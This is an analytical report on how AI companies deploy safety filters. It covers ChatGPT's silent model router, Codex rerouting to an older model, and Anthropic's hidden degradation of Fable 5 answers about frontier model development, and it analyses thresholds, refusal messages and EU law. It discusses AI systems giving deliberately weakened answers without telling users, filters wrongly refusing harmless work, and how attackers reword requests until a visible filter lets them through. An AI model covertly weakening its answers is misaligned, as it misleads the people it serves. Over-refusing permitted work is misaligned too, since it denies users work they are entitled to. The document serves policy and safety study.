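In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT, a program that decides which model answers each message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025) that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could switch from the user's chosen model to GPT-5 or a slower "reasoning" model. The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

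The Decoder reports that users got no notice of a switch. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they also couldn't turn the router off. A subscriber who had chosen the older GPT-4o could therefore read a reply from another model and believe that GPT-4o had written it. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. To them, a sudden change of tone in a personal conversation might have felt like a change in how the chatbot regarded them.

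Being able to ask which model they were talking to did not help users much. They had to suspect a switch first, and because each question was a new message, a different model might answer it. The Decoder also reports that prompts about the model's own persona could trigger the router, so asking "which model are you?" might conceivably have caused a switch.

Users discovered the switches by running tests. One of them, known as Lex, found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and others got similar results. The tests don't provide an error rate, because the testers chose the prompts. Whether these switches were errors also depends on how the router's purpose is defined. OpenAI had first described it as a safeguard for "acute distress". A switch triggered by a fond memory of a grandparent is a false positive by that standard, but it may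 be correct under Turley's broader description.

In his statement, Turley explained the router but did not promise to notify users or say how many messages it switched. The case for not telling users is stronger here than in the other two incidents. An earlier version of GPT-4o had affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, so a more careful model could protect someone in distress, and a notice that a safety system had flagged their message might make them feel judged. But a small label under each reply naming the model would have prevented the false belief without suggesting that the user had done anything wrong.

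### Codex requests that went to an older model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, the company treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges whether the prompt or answer is harmful or could seriously help an attacker. OpenAI used the results to track risky accounts and to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

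A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the day and felt very different. The subscriber switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. The log appears in the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The subscriber had also verified their identity with OpenAI, which should have restored access to the newer model, but the rerouting came back.

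Few people would read a log because a program felt slow, and slowness has many possible causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than the old one and wondered whether launch-day demand was the cause. Another suspected that OpenAI was secretly testing different models on its customers. The same thread quotes OpenAI as planning to add notices throughout Codex to tell users about the rerouting, which had started before the notices were ready.

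A software bug apparently caused some of the flags. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This account is second-hand and does not include the number of users affected. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned more generally that the safeguards might affect developers doing security work while the company adjusted its classifiers.

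According to the system card, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the monitor's second stage flagged were ones it was meant to catch. OpenAI accepted this low precision to miss fewer dangerous requests. But it had deliberately made the test difficult, using borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Precision in ordinary use could be higher or lower, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many people OpenAI rerouted by mistake in February.

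*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. Users were still reporting false flags, including one during routine work on a program's interface.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for GPT-5.6, a later model. Codex notifies the user when a request needs extra safety checks and may offer to retry it with a faster, less capable model. The user can accept or decline. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but this does not rule out silent switches by other means. It also says that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

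Visible notices can still mislead users. If an account has sent many requests that look risky, extra checks may temporarily run on all its requests. A programmer might then see a safety notice after asking how to change a font, and reasonably conclude that the font question had caused it.

### Claude Fable 5's weakened answers

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026. When one of its filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation fired, the user could see that an Opus model had taken over. Another safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", or work on building the most advanced language models. When it fired, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user.

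Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description from the system card. The examples of targeted work were systems for a model's initial training, software for spreading training across many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips. Anthropic named three methods in general terms:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
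- **Steering vectors** add a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, which pushes its output in a particular direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** uses extra training to adjust a small part of the model or a small add-on to it.

Fable 5 still produces the answer under all of these methods, so a log showing the model's name, like the one that exposed the Codex rerouting, would probably not have revealed them.

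Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If they sent 1% of all traffic, for example, the safeguard would affect about 3% of their requests. The 0.03% figure measures how often the safeguard fires, not how many answers were weakened by mistake.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from its intended effect, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the revised system card, Anthropic discloses that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but that result doesn't show how good the answers were when the classifier flagged a request by mistake.

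People learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, which researchers were circulating within hours of the launch. Goldman describes a sharp reaction, including from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. By 11 June the company had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

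Anthropic also replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The original wording can still be read in articles such as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic promised notices for future requests but didn't mention the answers it had already weakened. People who received those answers may still believe they were the best Fable 5 could produce.

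### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a filter misses one in ten rewordings of a forbidden request. Someone who tries once has a 10% chance of getting a useful answer. If she can see each time whether the filter fired, she can keep rewording her request until it doesn't. If the attempts are independent, her chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is

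1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

To keep that chance to 10%, the filter could miss only about one rewording in 475. It would have to cover a much wider range of wording, so it would also stop more harmless requests.

With a hidden safeguard, she can still send 50 versions and about five will get through, but she isn't told which. Hiding the safeguard therefore helps only if she can't tell a good answer from a weakened one. Companies that build frontier models are unusually good at telling the difference, since they can run the code, measure the result and compare it with what other models suggest. A student who asks a similar question out of curiosity usually can't, so the safeguard could easily have deceived the student for longer than it deceived the competitor it was meant to stop.

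Some of Anthropic's argument holds despite this objection. Testing advice about a large training run can take weeks and a lot of money, so even an expert might not quickly recognise a subtly worse design. Competitors could learn from the system card that the safeguard existed, but not which requests would trigger it.

Some evidence also supports the claimed trade-off. Anthropic warned of more false positives when it made the safeguard visible, and it conceded in the revised system card that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. But it published no false-positive rate for either version, so it is impossible to tell whether hiding the safeguard spared many harmless users or only a few.

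A hidden safeguard can do more harm than a visible one even if it has fewer false positives, because each hidden false positive can do more damage. A programmer who sees a fallback notice loses some time and perhaps some quality. If she unknowingly gets a weakened answer, she may build on it for a month. If a hidden mistake does ten times as much harm as a visible one, a hidden safeguard has to make fewer than a tenth as many mistakes to be better for harmless users.

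### What users lose when they aren't told

The most convincing objection is that users can't discount an answer if they don't know that someone has weakened it. Suppose an engineer asks whether her plan for training a small model will work on more computers. If she sees a notice that Opus 4.8 answered, she can ask another model or check the advice more carefully. Without the notice, she may abandon a good plan or conclude that the problem is harder than it is. The objection applies to all three cases, but less strongly to ChatGPT's router, which was supposed to switch to a model better suited to the conversation.

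Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about. When OpenAI's filter repeatedly blocks a harmless request, the company asks the user to send the exact safety message and the time it appeared. A user whose answer has been secretly weakened has no message to send. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests to find its errors, but it would not have received the complaints that might reveal a kind of mistake its reviewers hadn't thought of.

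#### Doubting the answers that weren't weakened

Once people know that a company secretly weakens some answers, they may start to doubt the others. How reasonable this is depends on who is asking. Suppose Fable 5 normally gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a weakened answer is bad 80% of the time. For a user whose requests are flagged at the average rate of 0.03%, Bayes' rule gives

P(weakened, given a bad answer) = (0.0003 × 0.8) / (0.0003 × 0.8 + 0.9997 × 0.1) = 0.24%

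She should almost always attribute a bad answer to an ordinary mistake. But if the safeguard flags 5% of requests from someone who builds training software, the same calculation gives about a 30% chance that the safeguard caused a bad answer, which is high enough for that person to suspect it whenever an answer is disappointing.

The objection is therefore strong for people who work near the targeted subject and weak for nearly everyone else. But most users don't know how often the safeguard would flag their own requests, so when a hidden safeguard becomes public, they can wrongly conclude that the company is sabotaging answers it never touched. A visible notice largely prevents this, as long as users believe it appears every time the safeguard intervenes.

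#### Effects on research

A hidden safeguard can also distort research on the model. Agents' Last Exam could score Fable 5's answers separately from Opus 4.8's because the fallback from one model to the other was visible. It could not have separated out answers that were weakened without notice. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 designs training software would have reported too low a score, with no way to correct it. Under the revised policy, Anthropic's API by default blocks requests that trigger the safeguard and returns a reason, so researchers can count them.

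The damage to other research was probably small. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested in posts quoted by Goldman that Fable 5 would refuse to help with AI for cancer and act "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The refusals would more likely have come from the visible biology filter than from the hidden safeguard. The hidden safeguard would have weakened answers about Alzheimer's research only if the classifier had misclassified medical research as frontier model development. That could have happened, but neither Neyshabur nor Anthropic gave an example.

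#### Secrecy and the restriction

Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, and notifying users does not address that objection. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was increasing the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but still called hiding it a serious mistake. People who share Anthropic's concerns about faster AI development can still think that users should know when it limits an answer.

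The secrecy may also have reduced trust in Anthropic's other safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Ball was one commentator writing during a public row. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary users came to agree with him, or whether the apology changed their minds.

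### What the affected users believed

The three incidents produced no measurements of what users believed before or after they learned the truth. The complaints are a poor substitute because they came from people who had noticed a switch or read about one, and users who did neither are the most likely to have kept a false belief.

The user study for *Let Them Down Easy!* is the closest experimental evidence. Participants rated vague answers as highly transparent, which suggests that people often fail to notice when a chatbot withholds something. A programmer who can run the code she receives might notice much sooner, but she might also blame her own instructions, since language models often do worse when a request is unclear.

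OpenAI and Anthropic could have found out how these interventions affected users much more easily than outside researchers could. If they kept records of the requests they had rerouted or weakened, they could have told those users about the intervention and asked which model they thought had answered, how far they had relied on the answer and whether they had noticed anything wrong. They could also have asked users whose requests had gone through normally the same questions, to learn how many people suspect an intervention when there was none.

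## What the evidence implies for deploying filters on language models

A company that runs a filter has to decide how likely harm must be before the filter intervenes. The standard answer, given in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose whichever option, intervening or not, has the lower expected cost. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud costs it far more than an annoyed customer does.

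### A cost rule for the threshold

Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful. If the filter stops it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × *M*, where *M* is the cost of a miss. Stopping the request is cheaper when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If letting a harmful request through is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance (about 0.01%) of being harmful. That includes requests that are 99.9% certain to be harmless.

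In an invented example, a classifier sorts a million requests by their probability of harm. The table gives losses in units of one false alarm.

| Probability of harm | Requests | Expected harmful requests | Cost of letting them all through | Cost of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 1 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 | 99,000 | 9,890 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 90 |

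The filter should stop everything except the requests in the top row. It would then flag 10,000 requests, about 20 of them correctly, so roughly 499 of every 500 flags would be wrong. Stopping only the 100 most suspicious requests would avoid 9,890 false alarms but let through about ten harmful requests, which together would do ten times as much harm as those false alarms.

A better classifier could use the same threshold and be right most of the time if it gave nearly all harmless requests a probability close to zero. That is hard in biology, where research on a cure can look like work on a weapon. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it justified blocking almost all biology questions by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That reasoning follows the rule that the threshold should be lower when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. For a rude joke, a miss may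 do no more harm than a false alarm, and the threshold would be 50%, so using a single threshold for every subject would be a mistake.

#### Scores that aren't probabilities

The rule works only with accurate probabilities, and a classifier's score may be far from one. Developers often train classifiers on a mix with many more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. In terms of odds, it is

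correct odds = classifier's odds × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in training)

If half the training examples were harmful but only one real request in 10,000 is, a request scored at 50% has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which is the threshold in the example. A company that mistook the scores for real probabilities and blocked every request scored above 0.01% would block some with as little as a one-in-100-million chance of being harmful.

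Lecture slides from LMU Munich recommend trying different thresholds on data the classifier hasn't seen and choosing the one with the lowest measured cost. In their bank loan example, the best threshold for one common type of classifier was far from the theoretical one.

The rule also assumes that stopping a request prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, because some attackers find the answer elsewhere, *M* counts for half as much and the threshold roughly doubles.

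*F* should include any false belief the intervention leaves behind, as well as the user's lost time. A company that counts only lost time will set its threshold too low. With a clearer message, each false alarm does less harm, so the same rule can justify more of them. Companies therefore have a safety reason to write clear messages, as well as courtesy.

### What to tell the user

In the example, a message accusing the user of making a harmful request would be false about 499 times in 500. A message calling the subject dangerous would be nearly as bad, because the classifier estimates the chance of misuse, not the danger to the person asking. A gardener who asks about fertilisers may trigger a filter meant for bomb-makers and wrongly conclude that her garden is dangerous, even though the filter worked as designed.

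Existing messages come close to making both mistakes. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, includes a sample explanation that a request to Fable 5 "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", where "violative" means rule-breaking. A sample in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is milder: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

Anthropic tells developers that harmless work can trigger the filter, and its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* also warns of false positives. Refusal messages should include this warning, since few people look up the documentation after a refusal.

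A better message might be: "An automated check for biology risks stopped this request. It often stops harmless requests, so this does not mean you did anything wrong or that the subject is dangerous." Nobody seems to have tested such a message. It could still mislead people, because in the experiments on AI labels, people read a verdict into wording that contained none. Mentioning danger, even to deny it, could also suggest that the subject is dangerous.

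If a question involves a danger to the user, such as mixing two cleaning products, the model should give the warning, because it can explain the danger. A filter's stock message can't do that, and a user who has seen many false alarms may not believe it.

#### Naming the category

When a filter stops a request, Anthropic's API can show the developer whether the reason was cybersecurity, biology, AI development, an attempt to extract the model's reasoning or some other harm. The category helps a user work out which file or phrase triggered the filter and whether to apply for professional access. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* found refusals with a reason much more transparent than blunt ones.

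Telling users which filter fired also gives attackers information, which was Anthropic's argument for hiding one of its safeguards. But an attacker who asks about viruses and sees a refusal can already guess that the biology filter fired, so naming the category tells them little more.

The user may not see the category, because the API sends it to the app's developer, who decides what to display, and it is sometimes blank. Anthropic tells developers that a filter's block and the model's own refusal arrive with the same "refusal" code, and that the category identifies the filter. If an app shows "Claude declined to answer" in both cases, it wrongly suggests, when a filter blocked the answer, that the model considered the question and objected to it.

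### Answering part of the question

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer where earlier models would have refused outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with the old approach by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded a little more suspiciously. The model was judging the user's apparent intent, although the answer would have been equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

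The new training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without practical details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. The model then practises, and each reply earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If it misjudges a harmless question as risky, the user loses some detail rather than the whole answer.

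Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. People rated replies to 2,000 real prompts on illegal or harmful activities without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

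An automated grader also scored replies to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe completions were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. They were slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe replies than o3, and its failures were milder. Of the replies that the grader judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

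The automated helpfulness grader gave bare refusals the lowest possible score, so a model trained to add alternatives was almost bound to do better. The human ratings don't have this problem, but OpenAI ran both evaluations on its own models. Neither evaluation measured what users believed afterwards or whether they had noticed that something was missing.

GPT-5's sample reply to the fireworks question states which details it is withholding and why. The reward favours open refusals, but the description of a general answer doesn't require the model to disclose that it has left anything out. A company that adopts the method should add that requirement, because participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* gave high marks for transparency to vague answers that hid their gaps.

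*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Users are then less likely to mistake a partial answer for a complete one, though people whose harmless questions are refused still don't get what they wanted.

### Passing the request to another model

A fallback usually inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does, because she still gets an answer. It suits risks that depend on how capable the model is. For example, Anthropic sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5 because that model can't help an attacker as much as Fable 5 can. A fallback would do little against a request for a threatening letter, because a weaker model could also write one well.

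Claude's apps automatically switch models when a request is flagged, but Anthropic lets users turn this off. The conversation then pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. This is a good option for someone who would rather have no answer than one from a weaker model.

Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and they could easily misinform their users by accident. When one model takes over from another, the API adds a marker to the reply. For about an hour afterwards, it may send later messages in the conversation directly to the fallback model. Those replies have no marker because no model declined the messages. An app that looks only for the marker would tell users about the switch once and then let them think that Fable 5 was back. The API does correctly name the model behind each reply in another field.

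Two models can write a single answer. If the filter fires while Fable 5 is writing and the app is displaying the text as it arrives, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. Fable 5 is already named as the author at the start of the reply, so the app needs to correct this when the marker arrives.

### Verified access and appeals

Verifying professionals gives the filter information that isn't in the text. Suppose a virology question has a 0.5% chance of being harmful when a member of the public asks it. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified researchers, Elkan's correction reduces this chance to about 0.005% for them, which is below the 0.01% threshold. The filter should block the question when it comes from the public and allow it when it comes from a verified researcher.

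Anthropic's programme for life scientists works in this way. OpenAI says that approval for Daybreak Blue, one level of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, covers only a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. A second level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. A security engineer with approval for one project could therefore still be refused in another and wrongly conclude that she had lost her approval.

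Verification does not help students, hobbyists and patients, who have no professional credentials to show. It also makes a researcher's account worth stealing, and a skilled insider could do more damage with the answers than a member of the public. The companies describe who can get access, but not how much these programmes reduce false alarms or how often people abuse them.

Appeals help mainly when the intervention lasts. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI lets people appeal by email or through its support staff if they think it has wrongly restricted their account. Appealing a single refusal would usually take longer than finding the answer elsewhere. A button marked "this was harmless" would work better for single refusals, because the reports would help the company find errors even if nobody replied to them. Users who were misled by a refusal would use neither method,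 because they accepted it as correct.

### A second check before intervening

Running a careful classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation. The early Anthropic filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers* increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The newer two-stage filter by Cunningham and colleagues was the most robust and efficient of the four versions they compared. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which a classifier that needs little computation is backed by a language model that needs more.

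A second check can remove most of the false alarms, but it helps overall only if it clears very few harmful requests. In the example, the filter flagged 9,980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones. A second classifier that cleared 95% of the harmless ones would prevent about 9,500 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the classifier would be worth adding only if it wrongly cleared fewer than one of the 20 harmful requests. Clearing two would make the overall result worse, even though the filter's precision would be about 17 times higher.

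This is a reason to pair the second check with a lower first threshold, so the two stages catch at least as many harmful requests as the single filter did. The second classifier also needs to make different mistakes from the first. If both learned from the same examples, they may both wrongly block the student who asks about vaccines.

### Which findings carry over from platforms

The arithmetic of base rates and thresholds is the same for posts and chatbot requests. In both cases, appeals and complaints establish a minimum number of errors, not an error rate.

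The finding that people follow wrong verdicts probably applies to any message that contains a verdict. A study by He and colleagues already found this with a chatbot that judged headlines. A chatbot that wrongly calls a subject dangerous would probably persuade many people who don't know the subject. It is less clear that a bare "I can't help with that" would persuade them, because they would have to reach the verdict themselves.

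The implied truth effect has a likely counterpart in chatbots. If users always see a notice when a weaker model answers, they can reasonably assume that a reply without one came from the model they chose. A company that announces most of its interventions but hides one kind therefore makes the hidden kind more deceptive. People might also assume that an answer is accurate because it passed a safety filter, although these filters screen for danger, not factual errors. Both ideas need testing on chatbots.

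The effect sizes measured for labels can't be assumed to hold for refusals. Readers can still see a labeled post, so they can weigh the label against the post, its source and other people's replies. A refusal withholds the content, often from a user who has no second source in view and is asking because she doesn't know the answer. A mistaken refusal could therefore mislead her more than a mistaken label would.

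In other ways, she is better off than someone reading a label on a stranger's post. She knows why she asked, so she can reject an accusation about her motives, whereas the reader can't check the stranger's honesty. She can also reword the question or ask a different chatbot within seconds.

Errors on platforms are public, so Twitter users were able to find out that the words "oxygen" and "frequency" triggered a COVID-19 label. Chatbot conversations are private, so thousands of people could get the same mistaken refusal without learning that anyone else had. Outsiders also can't collect refusals the way Ling and colleagues collected TikTok videos. The companies, or researchers they give access to, therefore have to do most of the measuring.

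### What companies should measure and publish

The most useful figure would be precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, estimated from a random sample of real flags. The sample needn't be large. If reviewers examined 1,000 flags and found two harmful requests, they could be fairly confident that precision was between 0.02% and 0.7%. That range is wide, but it shows that a message accusing the user would nearly always be wrong.

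Reviewers should separate requests that were probably malicious, harmless requests that the company stops on purpose, and requests that the filter was never meant to stop. If they combine the last two, they can't tell whether to change the policy or improve the classifier. They should also sample flags from several layers of the system, because a conversation may reach the second classifier without the user seeing any intervention.

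An average can hide large differences, so companies should also publish rates by subject, language and type of user. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) audited how chatbots handled election questions across languages and interfaces, and found that moderation was uneven and followed no consistent rules. Rates can also vary with the kind of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures false positives separately for short prompts, conversations with several turns, harmless requests that look harmful, and long samples of random traffic.

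Companies often don't know a user's age or ethnicity, and they shouldn't collect such details just to audit a filter. They can instead send identical questions from invented users with different biographies, as Victoria Li, Chen and Saphra did.

#### Testing what users believe

A company could test its messages on real users without letting through any request it would normally block. After the filter flags a request, the company would show the user a randomly chosen message, then ask why they thought the system had intervened and how dangerous they considered the subject. To detect a fall from 30% to 25% in the share who wrongly think the subject is dangerous, it would need about 1,250 answers for each message. It should leave out conversations about suicide and other crises, where a survey could do harm.

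Comparing messages would show which one misleads people least, but not how much they are misled by the intervention. To measure that, a company could compare users whose requests scored just above the filter's threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. Their questions should be very similar, so a sharp difference in beliefs at the threshold would probably be an effect of the intervention. However, few users answer surveys about their beliefs, and those who do may be unusually annoyed.

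System cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, contain only part of this information. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives refusal rates on prompts that the company wrote, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives its monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) on a deliberately difficult test. Neither figure measures precision in ordinary use.

### Legal duties to give reasons

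European law already gives some users a right to an explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict a user for providing information that is illegal or breaks their rules. Restrictions include removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending an account or all or part of a service. The statement must explain the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

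It is unclear whether this duty covers chatbots. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes hosting services as ones that store information provided by users at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores people's prompts and the customised chatbots they build. They would also count search engines as hosting services, though they acknowledge that legal scholars haven't agreed on this. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues instead that the Act probably doesn't cover tools that create content rather than spread other people's.

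The European Commission settled part of the dispute on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing risks to elections and users' well-being. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on the search function, and that the ordinary chat function may or may not be designated separately. A search engine's duties to assess risk also don't make it a hosting service under Article 17.

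Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, an ordinary refusal fits Article 17 poorly, because the system leaves the user's prompt in place and only declines to write something new. A lawyer could argue that each refusal suspends "part" of the service, but many refusals happen because the answer could be dangerous, not because the prompt broke a rule. Account suspensions fit the article much better, so a user might be entitled to reasons for a suspension but not for any mistaken refusals before it.

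OpenAI's wording is weaker than Article 17's. On its moderation page, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify people of an enforcement action and the reasons for it. Anthropic's API already returns a category and a short explanation, which are some of what a statement of reasons would contain, but the sample refusal includes no information about how to challenge the decision.

The reporting duties leave a similar gap. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the Act listed measures such as closing accounts and blocking shared conversations, but not refusals. Its section on accuracy and possible errors described a 42% improvement on an internal test but gave no error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and explains that the company counted warnings to users as suspensions of service. The number of suspensions therefore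 overstates how many people lost access.

The new designation may help outside researchers more than it helps individual users. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. A team studying public health could ask for a sample of refused medical questions, though OpenAI might reply that the designation covers only search.
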